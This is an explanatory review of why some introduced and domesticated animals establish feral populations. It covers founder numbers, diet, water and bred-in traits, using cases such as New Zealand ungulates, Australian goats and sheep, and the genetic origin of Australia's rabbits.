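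Between about 1851 and 1926 settlers released 14 species of ungulates (hoofed mammals) in New Zealand, mostly for hunting. *Propagule Size and the Relative Success of Exotic Ungulate and Bird Introductions* (Forsyth and Duncan, 2001) reports that 11 of the species established wild populations. Settlers released very few animals of the three species that failed: two alpacas, three blue sheep (a wild Himalayan species) and five mule deer. The only species that succeeded with so few founders was the sambar deer, with four.

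Comparing species this way cannot separate the effect of the number of animals released from that of other traits, such as maximum life span, which was longer in the unsuccessful species. Forsyth and Duncan therefore compared separate releases of the same species. Six species had both successes and failures, and in five of them every successful release involved more animals than the failed ones. Red deer were the exception, because some releases of three animals succeeded and others failed. Of all the releases with known numbers, all ten with six or more animals succeeded, and 13 of the 16 smaller ones failed.

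Such a sharp divide is hard to explain by chance alone. In the birth-death model, four out of five small releases would fail only if deaths were almost as common as births, and then several of the larger releases should have failed too. The smallest groups seem to have had an additional handicap, perhaps an Allee effect or, in some groups, the lack of a male or a female. A mated pair could be enough, since sambar deer twice established themselves from one.

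Most of the 11 successful species breed slowly. Nine typically bear one young a year, while the mule deer, which failed, usually has two. New Zealand, where the animals were released, was also unusually safe. It had no predators of ungulates apart from people, few competing grazers, and suitable habitat at all but one of the release sites. Adult survival was probably high, so six founders may be far too few in places with wolves or dingoes.

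Forsyth and Duncan left out pigs, cattle, goats, horses and sheep, which came to New Zealand mainly as livestock. They also left out llamas, which failed there too, because they found no record of how many were released. Llama introductions have therefore failed at least twice, in Australia and New Zealand, and the New Zealand one may have been tiny. Forsyth and Duncan think alpacas would probably have succeeded if people had released six or more. We can't tell from this evidence whether domestication has made llamas and alpacas unfit to live in the wild.

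Birds introduced to New Zealand were less likely to establish populations than ungulates. Only 29 of 79 bird species did so, and when equal numbers were released, ungulates were much more likely to succeed. Birds can generally multiply faster, but their adults die at a higher rate, and they faced rats, cats and stoats. People may also have chosen release sites more carefully for ungulates.

### Are release numbers the main cause?

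Researchers who study introduced birds disagree about how much the number released matters. Many biologists treat propagule pressure, the total number of a species that people release in a place over all attempts, as the best predictor of success. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* disputes this, finding that a database of 832 records does not support propagule pressure as the primary cause of success. *Determinants of establishment success in introduced birds* (2001) compares bird introductions worldwide, allowing for differences between species and regions, and concludes that success depends on how well the physical environment at the release site suits the species.

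Poor records are part of the problem. Critics of the New Zealand bird studies complained that researchers had used inconsistent release numbers, and Pipek (2015) concedes that the complaint had some merit. But Pipek also found that the critics had listed some birds as released by an acclimatisation society in its own region when the birds had gone elsewhere in New Zealand or abroad. Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues point out in *Global patterns of introduction effort and establishment success in birds* that nobody recorded the number of birds released for most introductions.

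The comparison within species in New Zealand is therefore more useful than its small size suggests, because red deer have the same biology wherever people release them. But people might have released more animals where they expected them to do well. The number of founders and the conditions can also both matter. In the birth-death model, conditions determine whether births exceed deaths, and when they do, the number of founders determines the risk that the population dies out by chance.

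### Breeding rate across mammals

Pigs, cats and rabbits breed fast and are widely feral, and the broadest comparison of mammals gives some support to the idea that fast breeding is the main cause. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) covers 232 species that people had introduced outside their native ranges and 3,458 that they had not. Complete breeding data were available for 518 of these species, 172 of them introduced. The paper examines in turn which species people had introduced, which of 149 introduced species had established themselves, and which of 74 established species had spread widely.

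Capellini and colleagues measured introduction effort by the number of places where people had released a species, and compared species released in more than four places with the rest. Their statistical model accounted for ancestry because related species, such as two species of deer, are alike partly through shared descent and so are not fully independent cases.

Capellini and colleagues report that each additional young per litter raised a species' relative chance of introduction by 3.6%, establishment by 3.8% and spread by 4.9%. Each additional litter a year raised the chance of spread by 3.8%, though the evidence was weaker. Greater introduction effort clearly improved the chances of both establishment and spread. A longer breeding life also seemed to help establishment, but this was less certain.

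The sizes of these effects are harder to trust than their direction. Capellini and colleagues also report that one extra day of breeding life raised the relative chance of establishment by 1.8%. If so, an extra month would raise it by more than half, which is not believable. They converted all the breeding traits to logarithms, so one unit in their model is a tenfold increase, not one extra day or offspring. The percentages probably describe much larger differences between species than the paper's wording suggests.

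Capellini and colleagues also tested a rival theory that species do better at low numbers if they spread their breeding over many attempts, because they can skip a bad year. They found no support for it at establishment or spread. People had tended to introduce species with large, frequent litters and long breeding lives, so most of the animals compared were already good candidates. The models also leave out how closely a species lives with people, which other researchers have found to predict success.

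The study's definition of success also limits what we can learn from it about sheep. A species counts as established if at least one introduced population has lasted as long as the species' maximum lifespan. A single lasting island population would be enough for sheep to qualify, and even the dwindling Kimberley flock would count because it lasted about 40 years. The study is good evidence that large litters help mammals in general establish populations, but it cannot explain why sheep succeed in so few places.

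Variation within a species may also matter. *Variability in life-history traits is correlated with establishment success of alien mammals*, a conference abstract covering 511 introductions of 97 species, reports that species with more variable adult body size and pregnancy length established more often, even after allowing for the number of animals released. Species whose newborns varied more in size established less often.

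### Why numbers do not explain sheep and goats

Founder numbers do not seem to explain why goats go feral more readily than sheep. People have shipped sheep around the world for as long as goats and have lost many of them. Feral sheep are almost unknown on the Australian mainland, despite the enormous number of possible founders there.

Stray sheep often cannot found a population because their group lacks a ram. Goat releases have failed in some places, including Sable Island. We cannot calculate what proportion of sheep and goat releases succeeded because we don't have complete counts of releases and failures for either species.

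Chance can easily wipe out a handful of sheep, but it is a poor explanation for the failure of more than 300 in the Kimberley. If 150 of them were breeding ewes and births exceeded deaths by only 2%, the birth-death model gives a 5% chance that the flock would ever die out. At the annual growth rate of 0.88 in the hypothetical sheep example, 300 animals would have fallen to about two in 40 years, so the real decline was probably somewhat slower.

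Merinos multiplied on Santa Cruz Island, so sheep can bear enough lambs to sustain a feral population, even if goats have twins more often. The Kimberley sheep probably failed because too few ewes and lambs survived, or because the ewes were too poorly fed to breed. Releasing another 300 sheep there would only have delayed the failure.

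## Diet, water and shelter

The Kimberley ewes may have found too little food to breed. Researchers often cite diet to explain why other species succeed. Ballari and Barrios-García (2013), in *A review of wild boar Sus scrofa diet*, argue that pigs have established populations almost everywhere people took them because they adapt to so many foods. Lepczyk and colleagues (2023), in *A global synthesis and assessment of free-ranging domestic cat diet*, give a generalist diet as one reason cats have invaded so much of the world.

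An animal called a "generalist" may eat many kinds of food, change foods with the seasons, live on tough, low-protein plants, or need little drinking water. It can have some of these abilities without the others. Pigs eat almost anything but digest fibre badly, whereas donkeys do well on coarse, dry plants. Cats need meat but can go without drinking for months. All three species are widely feral, so none of these abilities can be essential.

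The number of foods a species eats can also be a poor guide to why it established feral populations. A species that lives in more places meets more kinds of food, so a long list may be a result of its spread rather than a cause. A fair test would compare species that established themselves with species that failed, but most diet studies cover only those that succeeded.

### Pigs

Ballari and Barrios-García gathered 78 studies of wild boar, feral pigs and their hybrids, half from the native range and half from the introduced range. Plants made up 93% of the food by volume in the native range and 87% in the introduced range. Pigs ate animals often, but usually in small amounts. In one American study, 94% of stomachs contained animal matter, but it rarely exceeded 2% of the diet. Stomach contents probably understate how much animal matter pigs eat, because pigs digest soft tissue within four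 or five hours.

Pigs can graze, eat fallen fruit, hunt, and root, which means digging with the snout for roots, bulbs and invertebrates. They root most when food above ground is scarce, as in winter and early spring, and so reach food that most grazing animals cannot. They eat fresh shoots in spring and acorns in autumn and winter. *Using multi-scale behavioral investigations to inform wild pig (Sus scrofa) population management* reports that nuts such as acorns were present all year in the stomachs of 88 wild pigs but were scarcest in spring. Pigs also eat animals when these are easiest to catch. *DNA metabarcoding reveals consumption of diverse community of amphibians* cites evidence that wild boar ate more ducks during the moult.

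This switching matters because pigs cannot simply eat more grass when better food runs out. Pigs have a single stomach and digest cellulose, the main fibre in plants, less efficiently than cattle or sheep. According to *Assessing the utility of metabarcoding for diet analyses*, they therefore prefer acorns and other foods rich in starch, sugar or protein, and turn to fungi, eggs and small animals when those run short. Acorns are low in protein, and some researchers think pigs eat animals to make up for this, though Ballari and Barrios-García say the idea still needs testing.

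In much of Europe, wild boar get their rich food from farms. Crops made up almost 90% of boar stomach contents by volume in one Spanish study. Elsewhere, food people put out for them, mainly maize, reached 55%. Boar that feed this way show how well the species exploits people, but they are weaker evidence of how it would manage alone. Pigs in the introduced range are better evidence of that, since researchers report crop damage there less often.

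Introduced pigs may find some food easier to get than their ancestors did. Animal matter made up 1 to 16% of pigs' diet by volume in their native range and from 2% to more than 33% in their introduced range. Ballari and Barrios-García suggest that prey that evolved without pigs is worse at avoiding them.

The closest thing to a comparison with a failed species comes from Auckland Island, where feral pigs have lived since the nineteenth century but no flock of sheep lasted. The review lists toadstools, yellow-eyed penguins and Auckland Island prions, a kind of seabird, among the foods of pigs in the New Zealand region. Sheep would eat few of these. The pigs' wider diet may well explain their success on the island, but pigs and sheep differ in too many other ways for this one case to be conclusive.

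### Donkeys

Donkeys' digestion gives them an advantage over cattle, sheep and goats where forage is coarse but plentiful. Cattle, sheep and goats ferment their food in the rumen, the first chamber of the stomach, and keep it there until it has broken into small pieces. This extracts a great deal from each mouthful but limits how much they can eat when the food is coarse. Donkeys ferment food in the large intestine, and it passes through them faster, so they can make up for poor forage by eating more of it. *Feral Donkey Distribution and Ecological Impacts in a Hyper-Arid Region* describes donkeys in Arabia that owners set free after a road network replaced them as transport from the 1970s. Donkeys probably descend from the African wild ass, a desert animal, so living in a desert requires less change from them than from most livestock.

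Donkeys also dig for water. *Equids engineer desert water availability* (Lundgren et al., 2021) reports that feral donkeys and horses in North American deserts dug wells up to two metres deep to reach groundwater. The researchers surveyed four streams in the Sonoran Desert every two to four weeks. The wells shortened the distance between water sources and at times held the only water available. Midsummer temperatures came close to 50°C, according to *Feral donkeys are digging wells, giving water to wildlife*, an article from the University of Technology Sydney.

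Most other members of the horse family dig wells too, so donkeys probably kept the ability through domestication. Digging helps only where groundwater lies close to the surface, as it does beneath some dry streambeds. The study measured how the wells affected water supply, wildlife and tree seedlings, so its results don't show how many donkeys would have died without them.

In a letter to *Science*, *Feral equids' varied effects on ecosystems* (2021), other researchers objected to the study, saying that Lundgren and colleagues had presented feral donkeys and horses as beneficial and passed over a large body of research on the damage they do to dry land. The dispute is about whether the animals are good for deserts and has little bearing on how they survive there.

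### Cats

Cats need a high-protein diet of animal tissue, so they are not generalists in the sense of being able to live on many kinds of food. They eat some plants but cannot turn them into the amino acids and vitamins they need. However, they can survive for months on the water in their prey and the water their bodies produce as they break down food, so they can live on a dry island if there is enough prey.

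Within this restriction, cats eat a very wide range of prey. Lepczyk and colleagues combined 533 studies and counted 2,084 species that cats had eaten, including 981 birds, 463 reptiles and 431 mammals. A database of 103 other mammalian carnivores listed only 823 prey species in total. The leopard had the most, with 214.

Part of the gap reflects how much people have studied cats. Most new studies added previously unrecorded species, so the total depends heavily on how many places researchers have visited. The total also includes carrion and the prey of pet cats that go outdoors. A single cat's diet is much narrower than the world list. *Cat predation of Kangaroo Island dunnarts in aftermath of bushfire* reports that more than half of the 86 feral cats examined had eaten house mice, which made up 36% of the vertebrate prey. *Distinctive diets of eutherian predators in Australia* reports that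 nine food items accounted for 80% of what cats in Australia ate, although several of the nine were whole groups, such as birds.

Cats may succeed because they can live on whichever small animals are common. Half of the vertebrate species on the world list weigh less than about 45 grams as adults, and a cat can catch prey of that size alone. Cats also adjust to competitors. *Mesopredator Management* describes an Australian experiment in which researchers reduced the number of red foxes at two sites and left two others alone. Cats at the sites with fewer foxes then ate more invertebrates and carrion, but the researchers found no change in the other kinds of prey they ate.

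The five species reported most often in studies of cat diets are the house mouse (in about 30% of the studies), the European rabbit, the black rat, the house sparrow and the brown rat. People have carried all five far beyond their native ranges, so many feral cats live on prey that people introduced.

Dogs show that a wide diet is not enough to sustain a feral population. They digest starch much better than cats do and can live on human refuse, yet the feral dogs of the Abruzzo could not replace their dead without other dogs joining from outside. A cat that leaves a village can feed itself on mice, but a dog has to find carrion, livestock or larger prey, which is harder to do alone.

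### Goats and sheep in the same country

Goats browse (eat the leaves and twigs of shrubs and trees) more than sheep do, but the difference is smaller than people often imply by calling goats browsers and sheep grazers, or grass eaters. Harrington (1986), in *Herbivore diet in a semi-arid Eucalyptus populnea woodland. 2. Feral goats*, watched goats feed in a shrubby part of New South Wales on seven occasions over two years. When forage was unlimited, they spent 63% of their time grazing and 28% browsing. They browsed most in dry conditions, when the pasture was poor.

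Harrington also observed sheep in that woodland and reported the results in *Herbivore diet in a semi-arid Eucalyptus populnea woodland. 1. Merino sheep*. The goats foraged evenly across the paddock and met most plants about as often as they occurred, while the sheep kept to areas where they rarely met plants they disliked. The sheep avoided one common grass once it had flowered and entered dead stands of it only when extremely hungry. Selective feeding gives an animal better food while there is a choice, but it is less useful in a drought.

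Pahl (2020), in *Macropods, feral goats, sheep and cattle*, describes how the diets of sheep, goats, cattle and kangaroos change as Australia's southern rangelands dry out. All four prefer green grass and forbs (soft-leaved plants other than grasses). As these run out, sheep, goats and cattle eat more mature grass and longer-lived forbs. Once the palatable forbs are gone, most of the animals live mainly on dry grass, but goats have already switched to shrubs and trees. Sheep and cattle do the same when grass also becomes scarce.

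Sheep can also switch foods. *Diets of mammalian herbivores in Australian arid, hilly shrublands* (Dawson and Ellis, 1996), a 12-year study, found that grass was important to sheep in wetter conditions and that they ate a lot of shrub in dry ones. Goats had broad diets with a strong preference for browse. Switching early probably helps goats stay in good condition as a drought sets in, but none of these studies followed the survival of unmanaged sheep and goats.

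Goats may also need less food than their size suggests. Munn, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Energy and water use by invasive goats (Capra hircus)*, tested the idea that goats succeed in Australia because they need little energy and water. They measured how much of each free-ranging goats used late in the dry summer. For a 30-kilogram goat that is not pregnant, their size-adjusted results work out at about 5.5 megajoules and 2.5 litres a day, including the water in its food. A pregnant goat used about a third more energy.

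The goats that were not pregnant used only 60% of the energy that a standard formula predicts for a mammal of their size, so land that could feed 60 typical mammals of a goat's weight could feed 100 goats. But mammals vary so much around the formula that the goats were still within the normal range. Without comparable figures for sheep, we can't tell whether low energy use gives goats an advantage over them.

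The effect of shelter is harder to separate from that of food. The New South Wales Government's *Feral goat* page reports that goats are most common on rocky or hilly country, which may protect them from dingoes. For *Goat movement patterns inform management of feral goat populations in semiarid rangelands* (2020), Moseby, Read and Andersen fitted 19 goats in South Australia with GPS collars between 2009 and 2018. The goats preferred shrubland more than a metre high, especially in hot weather. Tall shrubs provide both shade and food, so the goats could have been seeking either.

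### Water that people supply

Feral goats in the wetter east of New South Wales can get the water they need from plants, but those in the dry west must drink regularly, according to Russell, Letnic and Fleming (2010) in *Manipulating feral goat access to water in the Rangelands*. Graziers in the west have built tanks and bores for their sheep and cattle, and these have let goats spread further than they otherwise could. In two western reserves, goat activity decreased with distance from water and was rare beyond four kilometres.

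Fensham and Fairfax (2008), in *Water-remoteness for grazing relief in Australian arid-lands*, estimate the distance from water within which 95% of a population of other grazing animals will stay. The last column of the table gives the area of a circle with that radius, which is the land that a single tank makes available for grazing. The goat figure comes from Russell and colleagues and is only roughly comparable.

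| Animal | Usual limit from water | Land around one water point |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 3 km | 28 km² |
| Feral goat | about 4 km | 50 km² |
| Cattle | 6 km | 113 km² |
| Red kangaroo | 7 km | 154 km² |

Goats range one kilometre farther from water than sheep, which gives them nearly 80% more land around the same tank. Fensham and Fairfax found that in some large pastoral areas of eastern Australia, no place is more than seven kilometres from water.

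Russell and colleagues used fences to test the importance of water. Goats were drinking from tanks on farms and walking into neighbouring reserves to feed. The researchers put up goat-proof fences along the boundaries, eight kilometres long in two national parks and 15 in a conservation area, so goats had to walk about four kilometres from water to get round the end. They counted fresh goat dung along 100-metre strips on both sides in spring 2008, before the fences went up, and again a year later. Dung decreased significantly at the fenced sites but did not change along similar boundaries without goat-proof fences.

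Goats did not gather on the farm side of the fences. Russell and colleagues think the goats kept drinking at the same tanks but fed in another direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that water determines where goats feed, but only weak evidence about how many would survive if the tanks ran dry.

Moseby and colleagues found that feral goats in South Australia survived and bred without drinking from stock troughs or rock holes, though some used them now and then. The goats' yearly ranges averaged about 115 square kilometres for males and 160 for females. Over eight years, people used collared goats to find others and removed 9,725 from an area of 500 square kilometres. Some of these may have moved in from land with more water.

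The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dung shows where goats spend their time, and a goat with a tank nearby has little reason to leave it. The plants also differ from place to place, and goats eating moist leaves need to drink less than goats eating dry grass. Graziers' water probably lets goats live at higher densities and in more places. Moseby and colleagues conclude that closing water points and trapping at the remaining ones will not remove the last herds. A population that shrank after the tanks closed could still sustain itself at a lower number.

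### Why food and water are not enough for sheep

Sheep and goats eat many of the same plants, and sheep have had more help with water because graziers dug most of the bores for livestock. Yet of the two, only goats have gone feral in large numbers on the Australian mainland. The two animals differ moderately in how soon they turn to shrubs, but this difference seems too small to explain why.

Fences explain some of the contrast between goats and sheep. Russell and colleagues note that goats readily pass through ordinary stock fencing, so a farmer who can keep sheep in may still lose goats. But sheep also escape, and they seldom survive long.

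Australian farms support tens of millions of sheep, but only under management. A farmer can move a flock to better pasture, buy fodder or sell animals before a drought kills them. A stray ewe has to find enough to eat in the worst month of the worst year, and she may starve on land that supports a healthy flock in most seasons. She must also stay within reach of water, where the grass is often shortest because other animals gather there to drink.

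On Santa Cruz Island, however, feral sheep lived on food they found themselves at a density of almost one animal per hectare, so Merinos can feed themselves where conditions suit them. Hunger may kill some of the strays on the mainland, particularly in drought, but a diet of grass and shrubs does not in itself prevent sheep from going feral.

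## Traits bred into livestock that prevent life without human care

Sheep can find their own food in at least some of the places where they fail to go feral, so the cause may be traits that farmers have bred into them. Bred-in dependence is an inherited trait that breeders favoured, or that human care allowed to persist, and that makes an animal less likely to survive or reproduce once the care ends. Unlike the inexperience of an animal raised in a pen, such a trait passes to offspring born in the wild, as a ewe's fleece does to her lambs.

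Some of these traits kill or cripple the animal, some stop it from breeding unaided, and some are behaviours that have weakened because captive animals can manage without them. The kind of trait matters because a population's growth rate is adult survival plus the number of daughters per female that reach breeding age. A trait that kills lowers the growth rate but may still leave it above 1. A trait that stops all breeding leaves only adult survival, which is always below 1, so the population dies out however safe the place is and however many founders it had.

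The hypothetical sheep flock grew by 26% a year once its predators disappeared. A bred-in handicap would have to kill another 26 ewes in every 100 each year to stop that growth. On harsher land, where the flock would otherwise grow by 5%, five more deaths per 100 ewes would be enough. A flock can therefore survive on one island with a handicap that would make it die out on the mainland.

### How breeding creates dependence

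Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019), in *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals*, describe several ways in which breeding can leave animals unfit for life outside captivity. One is a trade-off between the trait a breeder wants and the animal's health. A single gene often affects several traits, and genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a breeder who chooses the fastest-growing birds may also be choosing weak legs or an overworked heart. Those birds would leave few young in the wild, but on a farm they only have to live long enough to breed.

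Relaxed selection occurs without any choice by the breeder. Mutations that slightly weaken a trait arise all the time, and in the wild their carriers tend to die or fail to breed. Under human care the carriers survive and breed as well as other animals, so the mutations accumulate. Small breeding groups make this worse because chance can spread a harmful mutation through the whole group. Gering and colleagues cite studies that found an excess of harmful mutations in dogs and horses.

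Captivity can also change animals in a single generation. In studies that Gering and colleagues cite, mostly of fish, one generation was enough to alter inherited traits and make the animals less successful than wild ones after release. New mutations could hardly have built up that quickly, so captivity probably favoured fish that already differed from the rest. Fish are only a rough guide to livestock, though. Gering and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume domestic animals are unfit for the wild and rarely test this.

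### Fleece and fast growth

Wild sheep moult their coat every year, and primitive breeds such as the Soay still shed their wool. Wool breeders selected sheep that kept their fleece until shearing, so a Merino's wool keeps growing year after year. An unshorn fleece is heavy and hot, and it can grow over the eyes. It also stays damp and dirty around the tail, where blowflies lay eggs and the maggots eat into the skin. Australian farmers shear their sheep every year, trim the wool around the tail and treat flocks against flies, but stray sheep do not get this care.

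Fleece is the clearest bred-in difference between sheep and goats. Most goats moult, apart from a few breeds such as the Angora, which farmers shear. An escaped goat therefore suffers less from the loss of human care than an escaped Merino, which needs shearing.

Yet the fleece does not make feral life impossible. Merinos multiplied unshorn on Santa Cruz Island, so births there outnumbered any deaths the fleece caused. Sheep on the Australian mainland face blowflies, long droughts and wild dogs, and a heavy fleece probably makes a ewe easier to catch. Without a death rate for unshorn Merinos on the mainland, it is impossible to tell how much the fleece contributes to their failure to go feral there.

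The sheep breeds on most modern farms need people to shear them because their fleece does not shed. Feral Soay and mouflon shed their fleece and never needed shearing.

Gering and colleagues report that disorders of the skeleton, circulation, metabolism and reproduction kill as many as 20% of the birds in a flock of meat chickens, and that biologists regard these disorders as side effects of breeding for fast growth. Farmers slaughter most meat chickens at about six weeks, but a hen does not lay until she is about six months old. If a flock kept losing a fifth of its birds every six weeks, about 41% would still be alive at 24 weeks (0.8⁴ = 0.41), not counting deaths from hunger, cold or predators.

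That estimate uses the worst flocks and could be too high or too low. Birds that keep gaining weight would put more strain on their hearts and legs. But a feral chicken would find less food than a farmed one and grow more slowly, which would ease the strain. Farmers ration feed to the parents of meat chickens for the same reason.

### Animals that cannot breed unaided

Bulldogs' short, stout bodies make them almost incapable of mating, according to Gering and colleagues, and they now rely on artificial insemination or physical help. They are still numerous because people like and breed them. A trait that would end a feral population in one generation can therefore spread widely under human care.

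Breeders have given male commercial turkeys such heavy, broad breasts that they cannot mate properly with the hens, so farmers artificially inseminate the hens. Without insemination, a flock would produce no chicks even with plenty of food and no predators.

*Getting Back to Nature* (Gering et al.) lists the turkey and the silkworm among domesticated animals with feral descendants, although people often describe both as wholly dependent on humans. For turkeys, both descriptions are right, depending on the strain. Feral turkeys have lived in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, since the 1860s. The founders of that population could still mate, unlike the broad-breasted strains that breeders developed in the twentieth century.

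The silkworm's place in the table is harder to defend because there is no feral population to cite. The reference in its row is for its domestication date, about 7,500 years ago. The adult moths cannot fly. A male can flutter and walk towards the scent of a female in the same tray, so the moths mate readily when kept together. Outdoors he could reach only a female close by, and she would have to lay her eggs near where she emerged from her cocoon. The caterpillars would then need mulberry leaves within crawling distance. Even a population that began well would thin out and suffer a strong Allee effect.

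All domestic silkworms share this handicap, so no older breed could establish a feral population as the Hawke's Bay turkeys did. Domestic silkworms can interbreed with their wild relative in East Asia, and some of their genes may survive in wild moths, but that would not make those moths feral. The silkworm therefore belongs among the species that cannot go feral, unless someone documents a feral population.

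In some cattle the obstacle is birth. Breeders of the Belgian Blue, a beef breed, favoured a gene variant that gives the animals extra muscle. The calves are often too broad for the birth canal, and vets deliver most purebred calves by caesarean section. Suppose that every cow calves once a year and that a failed birth kills both cow and calf. Both terms of the growth-rate sum then fall by the same proportion, and the share of births that can fail before the herd starts to shrink is

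share of failed births = 1 − (1 ÷ growth rate without failures)

A herd that would grow by 25% a year can lose one birth in five without shrinking, while a herd that would grow by 5% can lose only about one in 21. Vets perform some caesareans as a precaution, so fewer Belgian Blue births would be fatal without help than now end in a caesarean, but probably still too many for a purebred herd to last. A mixed herd would have better prospects, because cows that bore narrower calves would leave more daughters and the extra muscle would become rarer.

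Selection for production can also prevent breeding by changing behaviour. Hens stop laying when they sit on their eggs, so egg producers have favoured hens that seldom sit, and use incubators to hatch the chicks. A feral flock of such hens would raise few chicks despite laying many eggs. In most of these cases, other members of the species lack the trait.

| Trait | Animals that have it | What it lowers | Members of the species without it |
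|---|---|---|---|
| Fleece that does not shed | Wool breeds such as the Merino | Adult survival | Soay sheep, mouflon |
| Very fast growth | Commercial meat chickens | Survival to breeding age | Feral chickens on Kauai |
| Unwillingness to sit on eggs | Many egg-laying hens | Births | Hens of many older breeds |
| Body too stout to mate | Bulldogs | Births, to almost none | Village dogs |
| Heavy, broad breast | Commercial turkeys | Births, to almost none | Feral turkeys in Hawke's Bay |
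| Heavily muscled calves | Belgian Blue cattle | Births and cow survival | Feral cattle in Hawaii |
| Loss of flight | All domestic silkworms | Births among scattered moths | None |

### Behaviour that captivity no longer tests

Farm animals do not have to find a mate, defend a territory, search for food or choose a sheltered place to rear their young. Gering and colleagues list differences between wild and captive life, including mating, social life, diet, enemies and climate. Each difference removes the penalty for lacking some behaviour, which can then weaken.

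In the clearest measurement cited, laboratory mice responded less to predators than wild mice did, and their responses varied more from one mouse to another. This variation matters when animals escape. If a response has weakened in most of a stock but survives in a few animals, a large release will include some that can cope, and their young will inherit the ability. If the whole stock had lost the response completely, every release would fail for the same reason.

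Some changes in behaviour come from direct rather than relaxed selection. Farmers chose tame animals, and tameness seems to bring other changes with it. Foxes bred only for tameness also came to differ in their bodies and physiology. Gering and colleagues describe a group of wild mice in semi-captivity that developed white patches and shorter heads within ten years, apparently because people handled them often. Red junglefowl bred for tameness also changed in growth and metabolism. Researchers released none of these animals, so the studies show how quickly a domestic type can appear but not whether it would fail in the wild.

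### What domestication leaves intact

Farm breeds keep many of the behaviours that animals need in the wild. A sow on a modern farm still tries to build a nest before she gives birth, and pigs still root when they have soil to dig in. An escaped pig already has most of the skills a feral pig uses, and it does not need shearing or veterinary help.

Domestic ferrets in New Zealand are a good test of how much ability to live in the wild a small predator keeps after domestication. The ferret is a domesticated form of the European polecat. King (2023), in *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand*, reports that the feral ferrets there have no trace of polecat ancestry, so they survived without wild genes. Sheep farmers wanted ferrets to kill rabbits. Many died on the early voyages from Europe, and in 1882 the government set up breeding studs instead. Over the following decades, people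 distributed at least 75,000 ferrets around the South Island's sheep pastures and additional ferrets in the North Island.

Many of the cage-bred young adapted poorly to the wild, but the survivors founded what King calls the world's largest known population of truly feral ferrets. This fits the idea that domestication had weakened the behaviour needed to survive in the wild in many of the animals without removing it from all of them. Feral ferrets are still much easier to handle than trapped stoats, so tameness towards people has not prevented them from living without people.

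People released ferrets in huge numbers onto pastures full of rabbits, and no one can tell whether a few hundred would have been enough to establish a population. Farmers also turned to wild stoats and weasels because ferrets were not hardy enough for the cold high country. At least 7,838 stoats and weasels arrived between 1883 and 1892, about a tenth of the number of ferrets, and within six years people were reporting stoats in forests far from any known release. Ferrets still keep mainly to open country. Domestication may not explain this difference, however, because stoats are a different species and might have done better in forest than wild polecats too.

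### Domestic and wild rabbits in Australia and New Zealand

Rabbits make a better comparison, because colonists released domestic and wild animals of the same species in the same countries. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, combine historical records with genetic evidence. Five domestic rabbits reached Sydney in 1788 with the First Fleet, which founded the British colony. Colonists then bred rabbits around their houses and carried them to other settlements. Witnesses described tame animals with floppy ears and fancy coats, which are signs of domestication.

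Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, collected nearly 300 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits in Australia between 1788 and 1900. More than 90 date from before 1859. Most mainland releases failed, and the surviving populations stayed small and local. Rabbits also lived in Tasmania from the 1810s and in New Zealand from the 1820s for decades before becoming pests.

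On Christmas Day 1859, 24 rabbits arrived in Melbourne for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted to hunt them on his estate, Barwon Park, near Geelong. His family in Somerset had trouble finding wild rabbits. According to a relative, they took six half-grown rabbits from wild nests and tamed them, then bought seven grey rabbits that villagers had kept in hutches. The 13 evidently bred before or during the 80-day voyage.

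Austin reported in 1865 that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his estate. If he killed them in a single year, the population must have roughly tripled every year in the six years since his 24 rabbits arrived. The feral cat population of Marion Island grew by only 26% a year. Rabbits then spread across Australia at about 100 kilometres a year, and in 50 years they occupied an area 13 times as large as their native range in Spain and Portugal.

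*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) repeats the usual account that domestic breeds spread only locally, while the wild rabbits Austin released in 1859 overran Australia. But by then sheep farming had also changed the land, and better pasture could explain the invasion instead. If it does, rabbits from several of the earlier releases should have spread too, and today's rabbits should have several origins. If Austin's rabbits spread because they were better suited to life in the wild, rabbits all over the country should descend from them.

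### What the rabbits' DNA shows

Alves and colleagues sequenced the protein-coding parts of the genomes of 187 rabbits and grouped them by genetic similarity. The sample included 62 rabbits from mainland Australia, two from Tasmania, five from New Zealand, 55 wild rabbits each from Britain and France, and eight from different domestic breeds. Of the 62 mainland rabbits, 57 formed a single group, though some lived thousands of kilometres apart. The other five came from Sydney and from Cattai National Park, about 50 kilometres away.

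The four Sydney rabbits were mainly of domestic descent. The main group lay genetically between domestic and wild British rabbits, as one would expect if six wild and seven hutch rabbits had founded it. It most resembled wild rabbits from the south-west of Britain, near the Austins' home. Alves and colleagues checked this with rare gene variants, each found in only one British rabbit. The closer a British rabbit lived to the Austins' village, the more of its rare variants also turned up in Australia.

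Genetic diversity within Australia also points to Barwon Park as the starting point. When a few animals found each new population, some variation is lost at every step, so diversity should fall with distance from the origin. It was highest in Victoria and New South Wales and lowest in Western Australia. DNA inherited only from mothers indicates that the mainland rabbits in the sample descend from about five imported females, which is plausible for a shipment that began with 13 rabbits.

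Iannella, Peacock and colleagues (2019) had reached a different conclusion in *Genetic perspectives on the historical introduction of the European rabbit*. Rabbit Free Australia, a foundation that helped fund the study, reports that it covered 18 populations and found large genetic groups in Western Australia, southern Victoria and central New South Wales, along with distinct local clusters. Iannella and colleagues took this as a sign that several introductions had each become the centre of a regional expansion.

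Alves and colleagues answer that the earlier study did not compare the Australian rabbits with European or domestic ones. Regional differences can arise from several introductions, but also when one population expands quickly and loses different variants along different routes. Only comparison with the ancestral populations can show which of these happened. The case for a single main origin is therefore stronger, although a sample of 62 rabbits from a whole continent could easily miss other local populations.

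### Pasture and predators as rival explanations

Better pasture alone does not fit these results, because domestic rabbits were already living in several places when the pasture spread, and it should have helped them too. At least 30% of the 90 or more importations before Austin's, or about 27, were recorded as releases into the wild. Alves and colleagues know of only one mainland release, Austin's, with a record that mentions wild rabbits. If all these releases had been equally likely to start the invasion, the chance that it would be Austin's was about one in 28.

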